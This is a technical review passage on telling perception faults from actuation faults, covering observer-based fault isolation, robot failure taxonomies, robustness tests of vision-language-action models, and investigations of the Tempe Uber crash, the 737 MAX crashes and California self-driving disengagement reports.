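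The scheme assumes that only one class of fault can occur, and that every actuator and every unknown disturbance has its own immediate effect on how the readings change. For the actuators, this means the matrix *CB* has full column rank. A further condition ensures the observer is stable.

When Chen and Saif added a second motor to the linear model, the rank condition failed because both motors immediately affected the measured speed and no other reading. They switched to two observers, each ignoring one motor, and assumed a single fault. A motor fault then leaves the residual small in the observer that ignores that motor, whereas a sensor fault should raise both residuals.

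These conditions guarantee that the observer exists, but not that it reacts to sensor faults. The one-sensor cart satisfies them, but without the commands, its observer uses only the reading, so its position estimate equals the reading and its residual settles at zero. An engineer who followed the rule would blame the motor for every fault, including the drifting sensor. Chen and Saif's general method requires a residual that reacts to the other class of fault, so a designer has to check separately that it does.

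Zhang, Polycarpou and Parisini (2008), in *Isolation of Process and Sensor Faults*, identify a fault by ruling out the others. They use a bank of observers, each designed to estimate the size of one possible fault, such as a bias in the third sensor. If an observer's error grows larger than it could under that fault, engineers can rule the fault out. They have a diagnosis when only one fault is left. The method works for a class of nonlinear systems with imperfect models, but it requires a list of possible faults and assumes that only one occurs. If two faults on the list have effects that are too similar, engineers may be unable to tell which one occurred.

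### When separation is possible at all

For linear systems, Varga gives a test that does not depend on the choice of observer. Each fault has a column *G* that describes its effect on every sensor over time. Fault *j* is separable from a given group of other faults if its column adds something that the group's columns cannot reproduce:

$$\operatorname{rank}\,[\,G_{\text{others}}\;\; G_j\,] > \operatorname{rank}\, G_{\text{others}}$$

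*G*others also includes the columns for any unknown disturbances. For the one-sensor cart, the column for a push is 1/(*z* − 1) and the column for a sensor error is 1, where *z* is a shift of one step and dividing by *z* − 1 adds up all the pushes so far. Each column has one entry, so the rank is 1 whether we use one column or both, and the test fails. With two sensors, the column for a push becomes (1/(*z* − 1), 1/(*z* − 1)) and the column for an error in sensor 1 becomes (1, 0). Together they have rank 2, so the two faults are separable.

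Sheikhi and colleagues note that a system needs at least as many measured outputs as faults to separate every fault when they all occur at once. The cart has two sensors but three possible faults, so its table of alarms works only for one fault at a time.

In nonlinear systems, whether a fault can be isolated can change from moment to moment. Taheri, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning*, stack the readings and their rates of change into one vector, which each fault shifts in a particular direction. They define a fault as isolable at a given moment if and only if its direction is not a combination of the other faults' directions, which is equivalent to the angle between its direction and the space the others span being greater than zero. By their non-isolability theorem, if the angle is zero, no fixed linear formula applied to the vector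 can isolate the fault at that moment.

Their simulated spacecraft, for example, has four reaction wheels, which turn the craft by spinning, but a craft can turn about only three axes. The wheels are arranged in a pyramid, so any three can reproduce the effect of the fourth. The angle is therefore zero for every wheel if all four may be faulty at once. In the simulation only two wheels weaken, and the estimator includes a term that favours explanations with few faulty parts.

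The theorem assumes no disturbances and that a linear approximation around the fault-free path is accurate enough. It also covers only formulas that use the vector at a single instant, so a longer record may still allow a diagnosis when the angle is zero at one moment.

An angle greater than zero does not guarantee a diagnosis either. The one-sensor cart, rewritten in continuous time, easily passes the test of Taheri and colleagues, because a push changes the rate at which the reading moves, a sensor error changes the reading itself, and the two directions are at right angles. But the push and the drift still produce identical logs. The test does not detect this because it includes the size of a sensor error but not its rate of change, and does not require the formula to cancel out the cart's unknown true position. The cart fails Varga's rank test, which accounts for both.

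### Test inputs

In active diagnosis, engineers issue extra commands to see how the machine responds. These commands do not help separate the push from the drift, because the command does not appear in the equation for *r* in terms of *p* and *s*. The residual stays at 0.1 whatever the command. The same is true of any linear system with a known model if the faults are additive, meaning they add an error whose size does not depend on the command. Engineers who have to learn the model from data do need varied commands, and *A Data-driven Approach to Actuator and Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation and Estimation* (2016) lists this requirement among its assumptions.

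Test inputs can help reveal a fault that changes a gain. If the motor delivers only half of each command, the residual is −0.5*u*, which is zero when the cart is standing still with no command. *The Design of Auxiliary Signals for Robust Active Failure Detection* makes the general point that a linear system at rest with no input gives no output, which is consistent with both a healthy model and a failed one.

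At a command of −0.2 m, the weak motor gives a residual of 0.1, the same as the push or the drift. If the engineer reverses the command to +0.2 m, the weak motor's residual changes to −0.1, while the other two stay at 0.1. Without noise, two commands are enough to tell the weak motor from the push or the drift.

They cannot, however, distinguish the weak motor from a sensor that reports half the true distance. If the cart starts at zero, a command of 0.2 m produces a reading of 0.1 m in both cases. With the weak motor the cart really moved 0.1 m, and with the bad sensor it moved 0.2 m. Further commands also produce identical logs. Test inputs are useful only if some command would produce different readings under the suspected faults.

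Papers differ on whether a weak actuator counts as an additive fault. *A Data-driven Approach* (2016) lists loss of effectiveness as additive, while *Joint Observer Gain and Input Design for Asymptotic Active Fault Diagnosis* (2024) models actuator faults as multiplying the command and designs test inputs to find them. Both descriptions can be correct, since a motor that delivers half of each command *u* has an added error of −0.5*u*. But that error depends on the command, so the argument that test inputs don't help does not apply.

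Sheikhi and colleagues consider active methods especially useful when noise is strong or when a fault looks much like an ordinary disturbance. But finding the best test input is often a hard optimisation problem, and the test may disrupt the machine's work.

### What the log leaves out

All these methods assume that the log contains the commands the actuators received. Chen notes that engineers who have those commands can diagnose the machine without considering how the controller works. If they have only the controller's target, they also have to model the controller, and a robust controller may hide a fault by compensating for it. In *Active Fault Diagnosis for Stochastic Linear Systems*, Heirung and Mesbah (2018) name feedback controllers and uncertainty about the system as two of the main reasons operating data may not reveal a fault.

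The same problem can occur with the flight booking as with the cart. If the agent rereads the reservation after a reported success and still sees the morning flight, the log is the same whether the server lost the update or returned an old copy of the record.

Rereading the copy before it has caught up with the main database is like taking another reading from the drifting sensor. A query to the main database would serve as a second sensor, as long as it does not use the same copy. Without such a check, neither an engineer nor a language model can determine the cause from that log, because both explanations fit every line.

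## Robot fault classes and tests that degrade sensing or movement

An engineer can inspect a broken robot's hardware as well as its log, and may find a snapped cable or a flooded sensor. Roboticists have therefore sorted faults mostly by the part that broke, and those classes only partly match the division between degraded perception and degraded actuation. Other researchers deliberately impair either a robot's sensing or its movement to see which matters more, but the results depend heavily on how large a fault they choose.

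### Which parts break in the field

Carlson and Murphy (2005), in *How UGVs physically fail in the field*, examined 15 models of unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) used in search and rescue or by the military. They drew on ten studies, of which one covered the rescue work at the World Trade Center, one covered 13 robots in regular use over two years, and eight were field tests. They separate physical failures from human ones and assign each physical failure to one of five subsystems: effectors (the parts that move or grip, such as tracks and arms), sensors, the control system, power, and communications.

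*Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) classified 44 examples of failure from 13 studies. Effectors and the control system were the most common sources of physical failure, ahead of sensors, power and communications. On average, the robots ran 6 to 20 hours between failures, depending on the definition of failure.

These results do not show that moving is harder for a robot than sensing. Carlson chose the 44 examples as representative cases, so they do not include every failure. The robots are also more than twenty years old, and people drove many of them by radio. A weak radio link, one of the common problems Carlson lists, delays both the operator's video and the commands sent back, so it degrades both perception and actuation. A snapped track is also easier to find than a misread camera image, which may leave nothing to repair.

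Carlson divides human failures more finely, into slips, where the intention is right but badly carried out, and mistakes, where the intention is wrong. This distinction is close to the one between degraded actuation and decision errors. Slips were more common than mistakes.

### Misread data from a working sensor

A scheme that classifies faults by robot part has no obvious place for cases where the sensor works but the robot misreads its data. In Carlson's scheme, the nearest class is probably the control system, or human failure if the operator misread the picture.

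Wienke and Wrede (2017), in *Results of the Survey Failures in Robotics and Intelligent Systems*, asked robot developers, mostly university researchers, how often various kinds of fault had caused their systems to fail. They received 61 complete answers, and hardware was the most frequent cause. However, the question had a single option for hardware, so the result does not distinguish sensor faults from motor faults. Developers could also add causes in their own words. Wienke and Wrede classed "sensor failures" as hardware but "perception limitations" as environment, a category they had left out of the questionnaire because it "does not represent a real defect in any component". The questionnaire therefore did not list misreading the world as a fault, although eight of the added causes fell under environment.

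One developer described a robot that grasped an object, failed to detect that it had done so, and started grasping again. The developer blamed some mixture of sensor noise, a sensor that did not trigger, and a case the program did not handle. Wienke and Wrede tagged the bug as a coordination problem related to the environment, but it counts as degraded perception in this report because the robot had false information about its own hand.

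The fault classes in Thierauf and Scheutz's *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems* follow the perception and action loop more closely. They studied reports from about 450 dives by Sentry, a deep-sea robot, and divided hardware failures into input failures (a flooded sensor stops reporting), output failures (an actuator stops responding to commands) and failures of the whole system, such as a loss of power. They count poor results from correctly running code as software failures, so a program that misreads a good sonar image would be in the same class as one that steers badly.

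| Scheme | Broken sensor | Jammed actuator | Working sensor, misread data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlson | Sensor | Effector | Control system or human |
| Wienke and Wrede | Hardware | Hardware | Environment, logic or coordination |
| Thierauf and Scheutz | Hardware (input) | Hardware (output) | Software |

Even a clear part-based label can mislead. On one dive, a methane sensor mounted outside Sentry's hull caused so much uneven drag that the robot became hard to control above 0.6 metres per second, and its survey lines wandered. The part responsible was a sensor, but the fault degraded movement. Broad classes can also be applied inconsistently. When Thierauf and Scheutz had two language models classify the dive reports, the models agreed on only 264 of 387 classifications, and the researchers settled the other 123 by hand.

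Sorting faults while the robot is still running is even harder. Khalastchi and Kalech's survey, *On fault detection and diagnosis in robotic systems*, describes the demands of robotics as very challenging for traditional diagnosis methods. Some researchers only try to detect that something is wrong. Ramesh, Stolkin and Chiou (2022), in *Robot Vitals and Robot Health*, combine five measurements taken as the robot runs, including speed and laser-scanner noise, into one health score. Another of the five is the gap between two estimates of the robot's position, which grows when the wheels spin but the robot is stuck. A movement fault then shows up as a position error, and the combined score doesn't show whether the fault was in sensing or movement.

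### Injecting faults on purpose

Fault injection avoids the problem of diagnosis because the experimenter introduces a known fault and observes what happens. However, *Failure Detection and Diagnosis (FDD) in Robotic Systems*, from VALU3S, a European project on testing automated systems, warns that no set of injected faults covers everything that can go wrong, and that a fault inserted directly into a data stream may not show its full effect on the robot.

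*Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) presents FailBench, a simulator that tries to reproduce the physics of each fault. To weaken a joint, for example, it changes the simulated motor instead of just adding noise to the command. FailBench includes seven actuator faults, six sensor faults, three gripper faults and three power faults, each at four levels of severity from minor to critical. It classes control delay as a sensor fault, although a delay anywhere in the control loop makes both the robot's information and its movements late. The sensor faults mostly affect the robot's sense of its own joint positions, so they differ from faults such as a dirty camera lens.

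FailBench could support a direct comparison of sensor and actuator faults, but Nguyen and colleagues' experiment covers only dropped objects. They simulated four paths for a robot arm 60 times each, with a 25% chance of a drop on each run, and scored the harm done to nearby objects. Average harm ranged from 0.27 on the safest path to 5.6 on the most dangerous. Because the same gripper fault did about twenty times as much harm on one path as on another, giving any fault a fixed severity could be misleading.

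A comparison also needs some common measure of how large each fault is. Heydari Shahna, Mustalahti and Mattila (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Control for System Availability and Continuous Operation*, use one formula for both sides of a hydraulic robot weighing about 6,500 kg:

$$\text{faulty signal} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\text{true signal} + \varepsilon\,\text{false signal}$$

The signal is the measured wheel speed for a sensor and the command to the valve that drives the wheel for an actuator. In both cases, ε runs from 0 (healthy) to 1 (the true signal is lost). Heydari Shahna and colleagues assume that the robot may carry on through a brief total loss of a speed sensor but must stop at once if a valve signal is totally lost, even though ε is 1 in both cases. Their test on icy ground mixed sensor and actuator faults, so it does not show how much each contributed.

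### Is action the most fragile channel?

The most direct comparisons come from tests of vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that map camera images and an instruction directly to robot movements. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested several VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. It used 17 disturbances, of which five affect the robot's actions, six the camera image, three the environment and three the wording of the instruction.

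They conclude that action is the most fragile of the four. The success rate of π0, a VLA, fell from 96.0% to 52.4% when the noise level in its actions was 0.05 (2.5% of the range of possible actions), and to zero at 0.1 (5%). They measure image noise as a percentage of its own range.

Their main results, which use a fixed size for each disturbance, are less clear-cut. Some of the results for π0 are:

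| Disturbance | Size | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.0 |
| Dead pixels | 1 pixel in 10 | 20.8 |
| Constant action bias | 0.03 | 23.0 |
| Gaussian action noise | Standard deviation 0.3 | 31.4 |
| Gaussian image noise | Standard deviation 70 out of 255 | 51.4 |
| Uniform action noise | Up to 0.04 either way | 63.5 |
| Image shift | Up to 15% of the image | 74.6 |
| Motion blur | Mild | 93.7 |

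On average, π0 succeeded 44.5% of the time under the five action disturbances and 62.6% under the six image disturbances, which fits the paper's ranking. But dead pixels, an image disturbance, did the most harm of all 17 disturbances. OpenVLA, an older model, showed a similar pattern. It averaged about 18% under action disturbances and about 30% under image disturbances, but its worst single result, 0.8%, came from Gaussian image noise. The averages depend on which disturbances the researchers include and how strong they make them. Adding another mild image disturbance like motion blur would have raised the image average, while adding another severe one like dead pixels would have lowered it.

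The collapse at 0.1 is also hard to reconcile with the 31.4% success rate under Gaussian action noise three times as large. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), whose separate method is also called *RobustVLA*, found no such collapse when they too ran π0 on LIBERO and added Gaussian noise to its actions. Success was 77.5% at a standard deviation of 0.1, 42.5% at 0.2 and 18.4% at 0.3. Shifting the image reduced success to 31.2%, so in their tests it did more harm than action noise of 0.1 or 0.2 but less than noise of 0.3.

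### Why the doses are not comparable

An error of 5% of the action range is not equivalent to an error of 5% of the image range. An action is a short list of numbers that each control some part of the arm, while an image has thousands of pixels, and neighbouring pixels largely repeat each other. A robot doing delicate work may also use only a small part of its action range, so an error of 5% of that range could be as large as the intended movement.

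Even within the action channel, the size of the noise is a poor guide to its effect. Suppose that nothing corrects the errors for 100 steps. A constant bias of 0.03 adds up to 3.0. Uniform noise of up to 0.04 mostly cancels out, leaving a typical total of about 0.23. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 leaves a typical total of 3.0, the same as the bias, although the number describing it is ten times as large. Success rates follow the totals: 23.0% for the bias, 31.4% for the Gaussian noise and 63.5% for the uniform noise. (A real policy does correct some of its errors, so this is only a rough guide.)

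A fairer comparison would use faults of the size and frequency found in working robots. A camera in ordinary use would have far fewer dead pixels than one in ten, and whether an action bias of 0.03 is realistic depends on the arm. Field studies like Carlson's give some idea of which parts fail most often, but not of how far a worn joint typically misses its target.

Guo and colleagues say action is fragile because these models learn from a fixed set of recorded demonstrations. One wrong movement can take the robot into a situation that no recording covers, where it makes further errors. In theory, errors then grow with the square of the task's length, but only in proportion to the length if the robot learns from its own errors. In one task on a real arm, increasing the number of demonstrations from 25 to 100 raised π0's success under disturbances from 37.5% to 65.0%.

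Offline training is unlikely to be the only reason models cope badly with action noise. If it were, models that also practise should cope much better, and Zhang and colleagues' results do not show this. Averaged over their three noise levels, a model trained only on demonstrations (OpenVLA-OFT) succeeded 53.5% of the time. A model that had also practised in simulation (RIPT-VLA) succeeded 50.5% of the time, and their own method, which adds protection against noise, succeeded 54.8% of the time. These models differ in more than practice, so the comparison does not isolate its effect.

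Where the fault enters the loop may matter more. When Guo and colleagues trained π0 against disturbances, its success with dead pixels rose from 20.8% to 93.8%. The corrupted images must therefore have contained enough information, and the network had been misreading them. The same training raised success under Gaussian action noise only from 31.4% to 36.0%. Action noise enters after the network outputs an action, so the network can react to the result but cannot filter the noise out beforehand.

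Zhang and colleagues derive an upper limit on lost performance that has the same asymmetry:

$$\text{loss} \le \mathcal{O}(H L_r L_f^{H})\left(\epsilon_{\text{offline}} + \sum_i \delta_i + \lambda\epsilon_s + \sigma\sqrt{d}\right)$$

*H* is the number of steps, *L*ᵣ describes how strongly the reward responds to a deviation, and *L*_f describes how much a deviation can grow in one step. The first two terms in the bracket cover the model's initial shortfall against an expert and the changes from each round of training. The third is the observation error ε*ₛ* multiplied by λ, the policy's sensitivity to its observations, which training can reduce. The last term depends only on the action noise σ and the number of action components *d*, so changing the policy cannot reduce it. "Most fragile" may therefore partly mean "hardest to fix by retraining", in which case the remedy is a better actuator.

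### Does protection on one side help the other?

Guo and colleagues also tested BYOVLA, a method that finds the parts of an image that could mislead the model and paints over them. It raised π0's average success under image disturbances by 4.0 percentage points and made no difference under non-visual disturbances. That is unsurprising, since editing the image doesn't correct faults elsewhere, such as in the arm.

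Their own training method gives a better test, because they ran versions of it with each half removed. The averages for π0 are:

| Training added | Success under action disturbances (%) | Success under image disturbances (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 62.6 |
| Against action noise only | 52.8 | 62.0 |
| Against input disturbances only | 48.5 | 87.0 |
| Against both | 53.3 | 90.0 |

Training on disturbed inputs helped slightly with action disturbances, by 4.0 points. Training on action noise did not help with image disturbances on average, but its effect varied widely. Success with dead pixels doubled to 40.8%, while success with shifted images fell from 74.6% to 63.2%. Guo and colleagues conclude that robustness in one channel can benefit others, but this holds only for some disturbances.

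Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, showed that an ordinary VLA can follow the image more than the instruction. The model moved in the instructed direction in 98% of cases when the image matched the instruction, but in only 35% when the image came from a movement in the opposite direction. The researchers then pretrained a model on instructions and movements without images, before the usual training with a camera.

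On two tasks with a real robot arm, adding noise to the camera images lowered this pretrained model's success rate from 90.0% to 67.5%, and that of a model without pretraining from 50.0% to 27.5%. Both rates fell 22.5 points, but the pretrained model kept 75% of its score without noise, against 55% for the other. Whether pretraining made the robot more robust or simply more skilled therefore depends on whether the drop is measured in points or as a share of that score. The samples are small, at 20 trials per task. A model pretrained with images did better on one task with noise (65%) than without it (55%), which is probably chance.

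### Both sides at once

Zhang and colleagues also combined a rotated image with action noise of 0.1, which gives three of the four results needed to measure an interaction between the two. The fourth is the score without disturbances, which they do not report for π0 and OpenVLA. Lin and colleagues list published LIBERO scores for both models, which can be used instead.

| Model | No fault (%) | Rotated image (%) | Action noise (%) | Both (%) | Both, if losses simply added (%) |
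|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2 | 49.5 | 77.5 | 45.9 | 32.8 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 41.6 | 53.6 | 10.8 | 18.7 |

The two faults together did less damage than the sum of their separate effects for π0, but more for OpenVLA. The π0 result may be because many attempts that action noise would have spoiled had already failed from the rotated image. Zhang and colleagues' formula is a sum, but it only sets an upper limit, so actual losses need not add up. The borrowed scores come from other experiments, but an error of seven points in either score would not change the direction of either interaction.

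## Accident investigations and self-driving disengagement reports

Investigators can't rerun an accident with and without each fault, as experimenters can with a robot. They have to estimate what would have happened if one thing had been different, using recordings, simulations and occasionally a similar event that ended well. They found more than one change that could have prevented a fatal crash of a self-driving test car in 2018, and the same was true of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Companies that test self-driving cars also file routine reports when a driver takes over, which are far more numerous than accident reports but much less detailed.

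### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber had fitted a Volvo SUV with its own driving system and put an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), in which the US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data:

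| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
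| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Detects an emergency but holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The sensors worked, and the car tracked the woman until the impact. But each time the software changed how it classified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never recognized that she was walking across the road. It predicted that unknown objects would stay where they were and that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane. This was degraded perception, because the car misinterpreted its sensor data.

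The car then failed to brake, although its brakes were in good order. Uber's software held back braking for one second in an emergency, which it defined as any situation where avoiding a collision would take a deceleration above 7 m/s² or one that built up faster than 5 m/s³. If braking within those limits could still prevent the collision after that second, the car would brake. If not, it would only sound an alert and slow down gradually, even though harder braking would have softened the impact. Uber had added the pause, a restriction on the car's actions, because it worried that the car's perception would cause false alarms.

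The missing braking counts as degraded actuation if the agent is the software that plans the car's movements, because the pause blocked that software's action. It counts as a decision error if the agent is the whole driving system, because the pause was then a bad rule that the system itself used to choose what to do.

### What would have prevented the crash

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Uber then simulated the crash with a version from September 2018, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it and avoided her.

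Uber also changed the braking rules after the crash, so a simulation of the new software does not isolate the effect of better perception. But the distances suggest that better perception would have been enough for the car to stop in time. Under the old braking limits, a car travelling at 45 mph would need about 42 metres to stop, and the SUV was still about 75 metres away four seconds before impact.

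The benefit of changing only the braking rules depends on how hard the car is allowed to brake. Based on a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39 if it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within the old limits. Uber later let deceleration build up four times as fast, which would have lowered the impact speed to about 23 mph.

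The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have done better. Uber had switched it off during self-driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. It started braking only 1.4 seconds before the original impact, but slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a track test with a dummy, the standard car could also stop in time or slow down considerably. Volvo's system has its own sensing and its own braking rules, so its success does not show whether better sensing or better braking rules would have helped Uber's system more.

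An attentive operator would probably also have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The NTSB estimated that she would have had two to four seconds to react. The actual operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

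Better perception, Volvo's braking or an attentive operator would each probably have prevented the crash, so each could be assigned 100% of the failure, as in the earlier example of a pass-or-fail test. Choosing one as the probable cause involves a judgement about whose job it was to prevent the crash.

The investigators could not make the same distinction for the pedestrian, because there was no equivalent of the car's record of its classifications and plans. She may have failed to see the car or misjudged its speed, which would be an error of perception, or she may have seen it and assumed it would brake, which would be an error of judgement.

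### The 737 MAX crashes

The Boeing 737 MAX has sensors on both sides that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle is too high, the wing can stall. Software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could respond to a high reading by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, found MCAS was vulnerable to false readings because it relied on a single sensor.

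The first crash was Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018. As KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report PT. Lion Mentari Airlines Boeing 737-8 (MAX); PK-LQP* (2019) describes, the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one from take-off onwards. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS repeatedly trimmed the nose down. The captain countered this with nose-up trim and kept control for more than five minutes, then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The stabilizer moved further towards nose-down until pulling the control column with up to 103 pounds of force no longer stopped the descent.

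MCAS had degraded perception, but its actuator worked, since the trim system moved the stabilizer exactly as commanded. The pilots had problems with both perception and action. They received a false stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings, while the automatic trim worked against their commands.

The second crash, of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killed all 157 people on board. According to *Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ Operated by Ethiopian Airlines* (2022), by Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB), the left sensor reached 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, while the right one never went above 15.3. The last automatic trim command moved the stabilizer from 2.3 units to 1. Neutral is 4, and lower numbers push the nose down. The crew pulled with up to 110 pounds of force but could not stop the dive.

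The flight before the Lion Air crash was close to a controlled experiment, because the same aircraft had the same false reading but a different crew. After the aircraft had failed to climb properly three times, the captain switched off the electric trim, and the crew could then fly normally, trimming by hand. When he switched it back on while working through a checklist, the nose dropped again, so he switched it off and left it off. Disabling the trim motor had removed the danger even though the motor was working properly and the sensor was still wrong, so someone who looked only at which fix worked might have blamed the motor.

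The same measure, switching off the electric trim, may not have been enough on the Ethiopian flight. One automatic nose-down command had no effect, as would happen if the trim were off, yet the captain could not hold the flight path. The electric trim was working again before the final dive.

Better maintenance information might have prevented the Lion Air crash. After the earlier flight, the captain reported that speed and altitude readings disagreed and that a pressure warning light had come on, but he did not mention the stall warning, the runaway trim or switching the trim off. The engineer's procedures for the reported symptoms did not include testing the angle sensor's value. A message that the two angle sensors disagreed would have led to that test, but a software error had disabled the message on aircraft that, like this one, lacked an optional display.

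Comparing the two angle-of-attack sensors could have stopped MCAS from acting on a reading that the other sensor contradicted, though it would not have shown which sensor was wrong. Boeing later redesigned how the sensors work with MCAS.

Investigators agreed that the sensor reading in the Ethiopian crash was false but disagreed about the causes of the crash. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* gives the bureau's probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS due to the false angle. In its comments on the bureau's report, the NTSB argued that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked the vane off the sensor, and that the bureau had left out the NTSB's evidence for this. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance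 mattered more than the bureau's report allowed.

A correct reading would have prevented both accidents and the false stall warning. The case for calling perception the root cause is therefore stronger here than in Tempe. But if a bird can break a sensor, engineers cannot guarantee a correct reading, and they have more control over how the aircraft responds to a wrong one.

### California's disengagement reports

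Accident reports of this quality are rare, so researchers have also looked for patterns in disengagements, when a self-driving car leaves autonomous mode. California's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies testing such cars in the state to report each year how often they disengaged because the technology failed or the driver had to take over for safety. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), written for the US Department of Transportation, analysed the reports for 2022 and 2023.

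Each report listed the company, vehicle, date and type of road, whether a driver was present, and who started the disengagement. Companies described the cause in a free-text field with no set categories. They also decided for themselves which disengagements to count. Waymo, for example, simulated what would have happened without the takeover and left out cases where nothing bad would have followed.

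Human drivers started about 86% of the disengagements, some purely as a precaution. Only about 4% of the 14,778 reports over the two years had distinct descriptions. The rest repeated wording used elsewhere, so any analysis of the descriptions relies largely on about 540 phrases.

Khan and colleagues read each phrase and assigned it to a category. Their scheme follows an older one for human drivers, based on 1,183 crash reports from the early 1990s, which attributed 44% of crashes to recognition errors, 23% to decision errors and 8% to erratic actions. Recognition errors in the older scheme included inattention, so the Tempe operator's failure would count as one.

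The results for self-driving cars depended heavily on who was reporting. From 2022 to 2023, planning fell from 30% of reports to 9%, while prediction (estimating what other road users will do) rose from 19% to 30%. Apple filed 73% of the reports in the first year and 49% in the second, and its reports shifted more sharply. Planning fell from 32% of them to 8%, and prediction rose from 25% to 60%. Apple's cars may have changed, but so did some of the prompts that companies gave their drivers for describing a disengagement.

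The share of control problems also depended on the counting method. In 2023, it was 28% of the distinct descriptions but only 17% of the reports. Bosch, a newcomer that year, contributed 45% of the distinct descriptions, most of them about control.

Automating the sorting does not solve these problems. Khan and colleagues gave a large language model examples from 2022 and used it to sort the 2023 reports. It matched their own labels for 95% of the reports, but for only 78% of the distinct descriptions. Even a perfect match would show only that the model labels the phrases as the researchers do, and they caution that the phrases generally describe what the system did badly, not the root cause.

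### Where prediction belongs

Earlier studies of the California reports used different categories. Boggs, Arvin and Khattak (2020) started with 159,840 disengagements from 2014 to 2018 but could use only 5,731. Most of the rest came from two companies that described every driver takeover as "operator takeover". The table compares their results with those of the newer study and a small German field test described below.

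| Study | Events classified | Perception (%) | Planning (%) | Other categories (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boggs, Arvin and Khattak | 5,731 | 21 | 35 | Hardware and software 26, environment and other road users 12, control 7 |
| Khan and colleagues | 14,617 | 17 | 21 | Prediction 24, system 17, control 11, localization 9, outside the driving system 1 |
| Seegert and colleagues | 30 | 40 | 27 | Unneeded driver takeover 20, hardware 10, localization 3 |

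The categories and the definitions of a disengagement differ, so these figures do not show that planning has improved since 2018 or that perception is worse in Germany.

The main difficulty in comparing perception with decisions is where to put prediction, because that choice can change which side accounts for more of the causes. If predicting what other road users will do is part of the car's picture of the world, localization, perception and prediction together account for 50% of the causes in Khan and colleagues' data, and planning accounts for 21%. If prediction is part of deciding what to do, localization and perception account for 26%, and prediction and planning for 45%.

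A study of more than 2,500 disengagements from 2021, summarised by Khan and colleagues, grouped wrong predictions with missed objects and map errors as failures of the car's "world model". These failures accounted for 50% of disengagements, and faulty motion plans for 43%. Because the written reports were often ambiguous, the researchers also watched more than ten hours of road-test videos and found a similar pattern.

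Giving each event a single label also hides cases where several failures combined. The Tempe crash would fit under perception (the changing classification), prediction (the wrong path) or control (the missing braking), and a company describing it in a free-text field could have mentioned any one of these.

Khan and colleagues suggest their list of 38 detailed causes as a template for future disengagement and crash reports. Their next step was to look for the same causes in crash data, including reports filed under a standing order of the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Crash data would help show whether the problems that make drivers take over also cause harm.

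### A field test with the software open

Researchers who run the car themselves can inspect more than a brief written description of each disengagement. In *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests of a Prototypical Open-Source Level 4*, Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026) drove a Volkswagen van for 236 km around Munich. The van ran an adapted version of Autoware, an open-source driving system, and the researchers recorded the main inputs and outputs of each software module. An expert then reviewed each of the 30 disengagements and chose a primary cause.

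Perception errors caused 12 disengagements and planning errors caused eight. In eight of the perception cases, the software lost track of an object it had already detected. One of these objects was a bus directly ahead, and the planner, acting on the incorrect perception output, accelerated towards it. In the other four perception cases, the software misread a traffic light. The van passed 98.7% of traffic lights without a disengagement, but even a small error rate adds up over a realistic distance.

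The gap between perception and planning could easily be due to chance. If the disengagements were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 25% to 58% for perception and 14% to 44% for planning. They were probably not fully independent, since the van drove the same route on four consecutive days.

Some of the labels are also debatable. In six of the cases labeled as planning failures, the van stopped behind parked vehicles and stayed there because it could not distinguish a parked car from one waiting in a queue. Seegert and colleagues suggest that brake lights or hazard lights could help it do so. These cases could therefore count as perception failures, which would make the totals 18 for perception and two for planning.

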